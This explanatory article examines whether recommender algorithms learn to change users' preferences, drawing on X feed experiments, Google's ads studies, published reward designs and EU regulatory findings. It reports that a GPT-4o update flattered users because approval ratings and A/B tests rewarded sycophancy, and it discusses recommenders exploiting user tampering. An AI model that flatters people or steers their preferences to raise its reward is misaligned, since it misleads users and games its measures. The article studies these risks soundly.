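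In another experiment from 2025, researchers used a browser extension to move posts up or down in people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter) if they expressed anti-democratic attitudes or animosity towards the other party. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reranking influenced affective polarization, which had not changed when Guess and colleagues replaced the whole feed. One possible reason is that replacing a whole feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, for instance, people saw more political content but less incivility, and the two may have had opposite effects.

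The reranking experiment does not show whether the ordinary algorithm had an incentive to polarize anyone. The researchers chose which posts to move to test the effect on people. An algorithm trained on clicks might put the same hostile posts near the top because they get clicks immediately, whether or not anyone becomes more hostile.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues also tested X's own algorithm, without the company's cooperation. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active US users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. At the start, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of turning the algorithm both on and off. Of the 4,965 people who completed the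 final survey, about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

The table gives the average effect of switching feeds, in standard deviations, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. Positive numbers mean more engagement, more conservative or pro-Kremlin attitudes, more partisanship and polarization, or more following of conservative accounts.

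| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All attitudes on policy and current news | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
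| Following conservative accounts | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects on everything except partisanship and affective polarization, while switching it off had no statistically significant effects. A smaller sample doesn't explain the lack of significant effects from switching it off, because 3,759 people had started on the algorithmic feed and only 1,206 on the chronological one.

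The researchers collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed, and liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts from news organizations were 58% less common, and those from political activists were 27% more common. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had several times as many likes.

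Gauthier and colleagues think the effects were uneven because of the accounts people followed. People who switched to the algorithm discovered and followed conservative activists, but people who switched it off kept following the same accounts and so continued to see many of the same posts. If this is right, the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram may have influenced users despite the null result there. Most participants had probably used the algorithmic feed for years, and a chronological feed would still show them posts from the accounts they had found through it.

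Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from other users. In this sample, they were older and more likely to have a college degree. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for these and other recorded characteristics. But Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unrecorded trait, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to new content. The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

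One comparison in the study comes close to measuring preference. Among participants who started on the chronological feed, some spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed and others did not. At the end, the chronological feed would have contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts for the first group than for the second. The chronological rule is the same for everyone, so the difference reflects whom people had chosen to follow. But the two groups had not chosen from the same accounts, so people who already liked conservative commentary may have found more of it without any change in taste.

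The shift in opinions doesn't show that the algorithm gained from it. Engagement rose, but the algorithmic feed also contained far more popular posts and more entertainment, which could have raised engagement even if nobody's opinions changed. To attribute the gain to the shift, the researchers would need to know that users' more conservative views led them to use X more. The algorithm may also promote conservative posts for reasons unrelated to their effect on users, and the researchers note that such results can depend on the preferences of a platform's owner.

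### Google's test of learned clicking

Engineers at Google have measured whether users click more after being changed by what they were shown, though they studied ads rather than posts or videos. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied how the ads people had seen on Google's search page affected their later tendency to click on ads. They call a fall in this tendency "ads blindness" and a rise "ads sightedness".

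An ordinary A/B test can't isolate such a change, however long it runs. If one group gets more ads than the other, the number of clicks differs because there are more ads to click on, but also because people may have learned to ignore them. The immediate effect of showing more ads is usually much larger, and it varies with the season and other changes to the site. Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to correct for this variation with a statistical model.

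The engineers solved this by adding a post-period, in which both groups get the same ads after months of different treatments. If the groups were alike at the start, any difference in clicking must come from what they saw earlier. The engineers check that the groups started alike with a pre-period, in which both also get the same treatment.

The A-and-C example shows how the post-period reveals a preference shift. Suppose one group sees topic C for three rounds while another sees topic A. The C group clicks on 10% of items and the A group on 40%, so C looks like a mistake. If both groups then see A in the post-period, the C group clicks on 70% and the A group still clicks on 40%. The difference of 30 percentage points is the induced preference shift.

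A post-period gives no results until the treatment has ended, so Google added another comparison. The company identified users by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. In one group, the same cookies got the new treatment every day for months. For the second group, engineers drew different cookies each day from a large pool that otherwise got the old treatment. Both groups saw the same ads on any one day, but only the first had long experience of them. Google could therefore compare the groups to measure what users had learned so far.

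In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and colleagues (2015) followed ten changes to the number or ranking of ads in this way. Users' willingness to click moved towards a new stable level, quickly at first and then more slowly. It rose or fell depending on how relevant earlier ads had been and how good the pages they linked to were.

Cookies identify people imperfectly, because some users delete them and those who keep them for months may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that such a bias would be unlikely to follow the quality of the ads so closely. They also report that larger changes in treatment had larger effects, and that the method found no effect in tests where there should have been none. These checks are persuasive, but the company ran them itself, and the measurements are all group averages, so they don't show how any one person changed.

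Google acted on the results in 2011 by changing the auction that decides which ads appear, and in what order, to account for each ad's long-term effect on users. The change gave more weight to how satisfied people were after clicking. Over two years, Google also cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half, which it reports was good for both users and the business. Short-term tests might have favoured more ads, because they don't count the clicks a company loses once people learn to ignore its ads.

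In the terms used for recommenders, the incentive to change users was always present, but ordinary tests did not reveal it. Once engineers had measured the effect and added it to the auction's scoring, the auction ranked ads partly by their effect on users' later willingness to click. The auction did not have to plan ahead, because the engineers had already included the future gain in each ad's score.

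Few people would call the outcome manipulation, although users didn't know about it and Google profited from it. Someone who clicks more because past ads were useful has formed a reasonable expectation. They may want the same things as before and have changed only their opinion of Google's ads. In the technical sense this is still a change of preference, because the person chooses differently from the same options. But the experiment cannot distinguish a new expectation from a new desire, which limits what it shows about taste. A platform that ran a post-period for videos would have the same problem.

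### What a null result over weeks leaves open

If opinions or tastes follow a learning curve like the one for ads, a short experiment will catch only part of the change. Such a curve has the form 

share of the final effect after t days = 1 − e^(−kt), 

where a larger k means faster learning. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of the final effect appears after 70 days. A one-week experiment would then find about 7% of it, a seven-week experiment 38%, and a 90-day experiment 59%. If the final effect were 0.05 standard deviations, it would have reached only about 0.02 after seven weeks, which is below what even the large Facebook experiments could detect.

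Affective polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or roughly 0.03 a year. At that average rate, it would rise by less than 0.01 standard deviations in three months. If the scales are comparable, the experiments of 2020 could have missed an effect that small even if feeds had caused all of the increase. Feeds almost certainly did not cause all of it, because the increase began decades before social media existed.

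The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X study's researchers works, suggests in its summary that opinions on current issues are easier to change than deeper political identities, which may need much longer than several weeks to shift. This would fit the X results, in which views on Trump and Ukraine changed and partisanship did not, but so would the possibility that feeds never change partisanship.

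Experiments on individuals miss effects on groups as well. A user who moves to a chronological feed still has friends on the algorithmic one and reads what they share. The Twitter audit adds that ranking algorithms may change what people write, since authors learn which posts get attention. Everyone in an experiment reads posts from the same authors, so comparing the treatment and control groups does not reveal this influence.

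People who leave a platform for a while escape more of these influences. Gauthier and colleagues cite experiments in which people stopped using Facebook. Doing so reduced political polarization in a 2018 experiment and self-reported net votes for Trump in a 2020 one, though the effect on votes didn't meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. The 2018 polarization index included a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. That question measures exposure, so people's answers could change even if their attitudes didn't. Leaving Facebook also removes friends' posts, advertisements and the time spent scrolling, and the results don't show which of these mattered.

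These points don't make a null result evidence of slow change. The claim that feeds alter people over many years requires data from those years, and shorter experiments can at most show that it is still possible.

### How an experiment could isolate the incentive

Comparing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one tests too many differences at once. X's algorithm brings in accounts that the user doesn't follow, favours popular posts and demotes news organizations. Both a myopic system and a long-horizon system that was steering its users could do all of this. So if users change under the algorithmic feed, the change could be planned steering or unplanned drift.

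A better comparison would use two recommenders with the same content and the same reward for an immediate click. Only the long-horizon recommender would also be rewarded for later clicks. The company would randomly assign users to this system or the myopic one for several months, then give everyone the same feed. If the long-horizon group then clicked more, that system would have made its users more responsive than the myopic system did. Researchers could then search the records for the equivalent of topic C, an item that the long-horizon system kept showing even though it got fewer immediate clicks than the alternatives.

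Even that pattern would need checking, because a long-horizon system may show an unpopular item to learn what a user likes, as the simulated news recommender did in its first phase. It would then earn more because it knew the user better. The shared feed in the post-period helps with this if it ignores what either system has learned, since any remaining difference in clicks must then come from the users. The researchers could also show the suspected items to a randomly chosen group and see whether those people later clicked more on the content that the system went on to recommend.

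The test would still not show whether users were better or worse off. To find out, researchers would have to ask users about the change and look at effects that don't show up in clicks, such as sleep, mood and the accuracy of their beliefs about local crime.

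## What deployed recommenders optimize and what outsiders can observe

Several companies have described, in papers or published code, what their recommenders are rewarded for and how long after a recommendation the user's behaviour still counts. These descriptions also show whether a system could detect a change in someone's preferences. A system that receives the user's recent history can detect such a change and adapt to it, but it can learn to steer preferences only if the reward for a recommendation includes the user's later behaviour.

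### YouTube and Facebook

In 2019, engineers at YouTube described how they had used REINFORCE, the method from the prisoner's dilemma test, to train a recommender that chose among millions of videos. Videos the user ignored earned no reward. The reward for a clicked video included the user's activity over the next 4 to 10 hours, so a video watched at lunch could get credit for what the user watched that evening.

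The system had to learn from records of what older recommenders had shown. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains the difficulty with a simulation of ten items, in which item i earns a reward of i. The old recommender showed item i with probability (11 − i)/55, so it showed the worst items most. A learner that reinforces items by their reward in these records favours the middle ones, because i × (11 − i) is highest at 5 and 6. The learner finds item 10 if it gives more weight to records of items that its new policy would choose more often than the old recommender did.

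YouTube's correction reweighted one recommendation at a time, so the clicks that followed still depended on what the old system had shown next. This makes steering harder for a learner to discover. In the A-and-C example, records from a random recommender slightly favour starting with A, so training with this correction does not favour starting with C. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) presents a method that reweights several recommendations in a row and maximizes the total reward over a session. Records in which A followed C would then count for more, and the learner could learn that C followed by nine showings of A brings 4.6 clicks. But such records are rare. Even if a random system chooses between only two topics, any particular ten-round sequence appears in about one in 1,024 records, and a real library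 has far more than two items.

Facebook was using reinforcement learning by 2018. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the company's platform for training reinforcement learning models on large sets of logged data, and reports that these models outperformed and replaced supervised models in production. Facebook used the platform to choose which push notifications to send, among other things. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), the reward reflected people's activity on Facebook and the number of notifications sent.

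Horizon's algorithms included versions of deep Q-learning, which can take later rewards into account. If people who get too many notifications learn to ignore them, such a system could learn to send fewer, much as Google came to show fewer ads. It would do this because keeping users in the habit of responding brings reward later. This is a mild form of the incentive to influence users, and most people would welcome the result.

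### Short videos and posts

Some newer systems generate recommendations roughly as a language model generates words. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes one at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. OneRec represents each video by three tokens and predicts the tokens of the next video from the user's history of up to 100,000 videos. Kuaishou first trains it only to imitate what the company's older recommenders showed users, then uses reinforcement learning to improve on those recommenders.

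The reward comes from a second model, which combines clicks, likes, long views and other responses into one predicted score for a given user and video. OneRec generates 512 videos for a user, and the training compares each video's score with the others':

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

Training makes videos with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. The formula has no term for what the user does afterwards. If the only candidates were A and C, with scores of 0.4 and 0.1, A would get an advantage of +1 and C would get −1. Training would then discourage C, however much showing C improved the later rounds. The system tries out hundreds of candidates, but only for a single place in the feed, and the second model scores videos that the user may never see.

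Another step in OneRec's training might give a recommendation some credit for its influence within a session, even though the reward does not. The engineers fine-tune the system on recent viewing sessions, after discarding the half with the shortest play time. If a session contains several videos, an early one that makes people watch the later ones for longer makes the session more likely to pass this filter, and OneRec is then trained to imitate that recommendation.

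X has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. In notes to the release of May 2026, X (2026) describes a model built on the design of the language model Grok. The model reads a user's past engagement and predicts the probability of 15 actions on each post, among them liking, replying, lingering, following the author and reporting the post. The score is

Σ (weight × probability of the action),

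with negative weights for actions such as blocking, muting and reporting. A later step lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly.

The model scores each post without information about the other candidates, so it cannot choose one post to prepare the user for the next. But one of its 15 actions, following an author, takes a single tap and changes what the person sees for months. Gauthier and colleagues used this to explain why switching off X's algorithm had so little effect. A myopic score can reward a follow immediately, without counting the engagement it leads to.

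X first released this code on 20 January 2026 and promised updates every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Leibniz-HBI doubted that publishing part of the code would bring clarity, since Grok's role in ranking was unclear. The May release lets anyone run the whole process, but with a much smaller model than a large platform would use. X's notes do not give the values of the weights, so an outsider can see that a reply counts, but not how much or why X chose that amount.

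### How far ahead the rewards look

All these systems can respond to a user whose tastes have changed, but they differ in how long after a recommendation the user's reaction can still count towards it.

| System | What earns reward | Latest behaviour that counts |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2019 | Activity after a click | 4 to 10 hours later |
| Facebook notifications, 2018 | Activity on Facebook, with an adjustment for the volume of notifications | Responses to later notifications, if engineers give them weight |
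| Kuaishou's OneRec, 2025 | Predicted responses to a video | The response to that video |
| Session-level retrieval, 2026 | Total reward in a session | The end of the session |
| X, 2026 | Predicted actions on a post | The response to that post |

A recommender trained with reinforcement learning does not necessarily plan over weeks, because it may give distant rewards almost no weight even if it counts all future rewards. Engineers usually multiply each reward by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, so a click that comes k recommendations later counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one. For someone who sees 100 recommendations a day, a click a week later is 700 steps away and counts for about 0.09% of an immediate click if γ is 0.99, or about 50% if γ is 0.999.

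A system whose reward covers an evening could still learn to introduce a topic at seven o'clock and gain from it at nine. The reward would not directly encourage changing someone's politics if the gains came months later. OneRec and X's recommender, the two systems from 2025 and 2026 with the fullest public descriptions, optimize no further ahead than the next item. This is evidence against the claim that today's feeds have learned long-term persuasion from their rewards, though TikTok, Instagram and the current YouTube may work differently.

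### How A/B tests can bring the incentive back

Companies also use A/B tests to choose between versions of a system, then use data from the winner to help train the next version. YouTube developed its 2019 recommender this way, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that each improved version became the control in the next live test. If the tests measure users' behaviour over several weeks, selection can favour a version that changes users even though every version is myopic, much as Population-Based Training did.

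Suppose the user in the A-and-C example comments on C with probability 0.15 and never comments on A. Two versions of the recommender each pick the topic with the higher immediate score, which is the chance of a click plus a weight times the chance of a comment.

With a comment weight of 1, C scores 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25. A scores 0.4, so the system always shows A and gets 4.0 expected clicks in ten rounds. With a comment weight of 3, C scores 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. The system shows C in round one and in round two, when A's score has risen to 0.5. By round three, A's score is 0.6, so the system switches to A and keeps showing it, for a total of 5.0 expected clicks.

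Engineers who compare clicks over four rounds would keep the weight of 1, which gets 1.6 clicks against 1.4 for the weight of 3. Over ten rounds, they would keep the weight of 3. Neither version plans anything, and the engineers may conclude only that comments are a good sign of quality. But if C had no effect on the user, the version with the weight of 3 would keep showing C, get only 1.0 click over the ten rounds and lose the test. If "training" includes this selection, the result meets Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting user tampering.

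Companies do select in roughly this way. Kuaishou's engineers adjust the weights of the different responses in OneRec's reward, and they judged the system in live tests by time spent in the app and LT7, a measure of continued use over seven days. OneRec raised time spent by 0.54% in Kuaishou's main app and 1.24% in its lighter one, so differences of about 1% are large enough for a company to act on. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, written about an earlier release of Twitter's code, notes that platforms often change the weights in their ranking formulas.

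Published accounts of feeds show that companies reward longer use, but not how much of these gains, if any, came from changes in users' preferences. A new version can raise time spent because it predicts tastes better or finds more popular videos, and either effect would probably hide a small one from changed tastes. Google's work on ads remains the clearest documented case of such an effect, because the engineers measured how users had changed.

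OpenAI ran into a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI attributed this sycophancy to a combination of changes, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had released the update because users in A/B tests seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Ordinary testing had therefore favoured a system that exploited people's approval. The episode is not evidence that the chatbot changed what anyone wanted, however, because users who already enjoyed praise would have given the same ratings.

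### Leaving a category on Amazon

Outsiders without access to a company's tests can look for a trend in public data. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* did this with about 51 million Amazon book ratings left by some 15 million users between 1998 and 2018. For each user and period, the study calculated a revealed preference for a category such as thrillers by multiplying each rating by the book's relevance to the category and adding up the results. It then set thresholds two standard deviations above and below the user's recent average.

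Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of a user's preference values between one that is above the upper threshold and a later one that is below the lower threshold. With fixed thresholds of 20 and 4, someone whose values for thrillers run 22, 15, 10, 6 and 3 has a Barrier-to-Exit of 15 + 10 + 6 = 31. Someone whose values run 22, 10 and 3 has a Barrier-to-Exit of 10. The measure is meant to be higher for the first person because they had to give the system more evidence before it could register the change.

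The measure rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the two decades, after adjusting for how many ratings each user had made. The statistical result is strong, with nearly 85,000 observations, but its implications for Amazon's recommender are much less certain.

One reason is that the data contain no recommendations. Amazon's system relied on browsing and buying, and most customers never rate what they buy. The study kept only users who had more than 20 ratings and had left a category by its definition. These were roughly 51,000 people, about 0.3% of everyone in the data. Someone who never left thrillers has no Barrier-to-Exit value, so the results would omit anyone a recommender had trapped completely. They also omit anyone who dropped thrillers between one period and the next.

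The trend could also have other causes. The measure adds up ratings, so it would rise if people began rating books more generously. The few observations from Amazon's early years have a large influence on the slope. Each book's relevance to a category was also a guess, based on how often categories occurred together. The study's author concludes that it does not provide a "smoking gun".

The study's main limitation is that it has no comparison group that used Amazon without its recommendations. Such a group can reverse the conclusion that a trend alone suggests. The study cites earlier research on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by the University of Minnesota, where the range of films users saw narrowed slightly over time, but less for those who followed the recommendations than for those who ignored them.

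### What the official findings of 2026 establish

Regulators can demand internal documents that researchers never see. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender among the features at issue. The Commission based this finding on TikTok's risk assessments and internal data, a review of research, and interviews with experts. The Commission believes TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night.

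A finding against Facebook and Instagram followed in July (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). At the start of September, a Commission spokesperson said neither Meta nor TikTok had offered enough to close the cases (Eunews, 2026). In the United States, a jury found two large social media companies negligent for designing addictive platforms and awarded US$6 million in damages. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) calls this the first such verdict against major social media companies.

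These cases concern a company's duties, and a regulator or jury can decide them without knowing what an algorithm has learned. Designers choose to use infinite scroll, which could also keep people scrolling through a chronological feed. So a finding of addictive design does not show that a recommender gained by making anyone more compulsive.

A second preliminary finding against TikTok, dated 6 November 2026, concerns the recommender more directly. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which people who interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image get more and more of them. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* adds that, in the Commission's view, the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests to see less of something.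 This is evidence about what the recommender is rewarded for, and it supports the worry that engagement overrides what people say they want.

But a myopic system would produce the same rabbit hole, because it predicts that someone who watched three sad videos will watch a fourth, whether or not the person's preferences have changed. The Commission suggests TikTok could stop using viewing time as a signal. This would remove one way for a recommender to gain from changing users' preferences, but a long-horizon system rewarded for likes would still have others.

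Both TikTok findings are preliminary, and the company can contest them before any final decision. The Commission also wants TikTok to test its algorithm regularly, and such tests could be designed to look for a learned incentive.

### A test that could settle the question

Comparing a myopic recommender with a long-horizon one would not fully explain why their users came to differ, because a long-horizon system also plans in harmless ways, such as avoiding clickbait. A third version can isolate the incentive to change users by blocking the route to reward through preferences:

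| Version | Reward |
|---|---|
| Myopic | The immediate response |
| Long-horizon | All responses over the following weeks |
| Long-horizon, preference route blocked | The same later responses, calculated as if the user's preferences had followed a course that recommendations could not affect |

The company would assign users to the three versions at random, give every version the same library, and train each only on data from its own group. After several months, all users would choose from the same unpersonalized set of items, and they would do so again some months later to show whether any difference had lasted. If the second version had changed preferences more than the third, and its users then responded more to the content it had been promoting, the reward for changed preferences would be the likely cause. A bad model of how preferences would otherwise have developed could make the third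 version a worse recommender in general, so the company should check that the two long-horizon versions predict immediate clicks equally well.

Testing whether selection by A/B tests favours preference shifts needs a separate experiment. A company could run its usual tuning process twice from the same starting point. In the first series, it would keep the versions that did best with people who had used them for weeks. In the second, it would score each version on different users every day, as Google did with cookies, so that no version benefited from changes it had caused. The comment weight of 3 would lose in the second series, because each new user would be shown C and would click on it only 10% of the time. If the first series led to larger preference shifts than the second after many rounds, selection would be favouring versions that shift preferences.

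The effects may be small, so experiments need large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 15.7/d² people. For a difference of 0.02, that is about 39,000 per group, and a large platform could find enough users in a day. The experiment on X had almost 5,000 people in its final survey. Even if it had split them into two equal groups, it could have reliably detected only differences of about 0.08 or more.

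### Who could run it

Only the platforms can train different recommenders on their own users at this scale. Meta worked with outside researchers during the 2020 election, but the experiment changed how the feed was ordered without changing how the recommender was trained. Browser extensions that rerank posts can't change the training either. Researchers could give X's small published model invented user histories and see how its scores change. This would test what the model predicts, but not what it would learn from training on live users. A non-commercial site such as MovieLens could run the full comparison on willing users, but with smaller groups and weaker commercial pressure.

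Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers access to data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can ask for data that is already public on the platform. Since 29 October 2025, they can also apply for internal data if their work concerns systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to mental health. A national regulator vets the application and sends the request to the company, which may ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets. Even access to public data is in dispute. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok’s “addictive design” breaches the DSA* notes that the inquiry into TikTok also covers researchers' access to public data, with preliminary findings in October 2025.

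Old A/B tests may be the best evidence researchers can get under Article 40. It does not let them decide how a company trains its recommender, but the detailed rules give A/B test results as an example of data they can request. When a test ends, the company usually moves both groups to the same system, which creates something like Google's post-period without a new experiment. Researchers could request the records of tests that changed the reward's time horizon and compare what the two groups chose afterwards. They would have to account for differences in the items each group was shown, because a personalized feed still draws on each user's history from the test.
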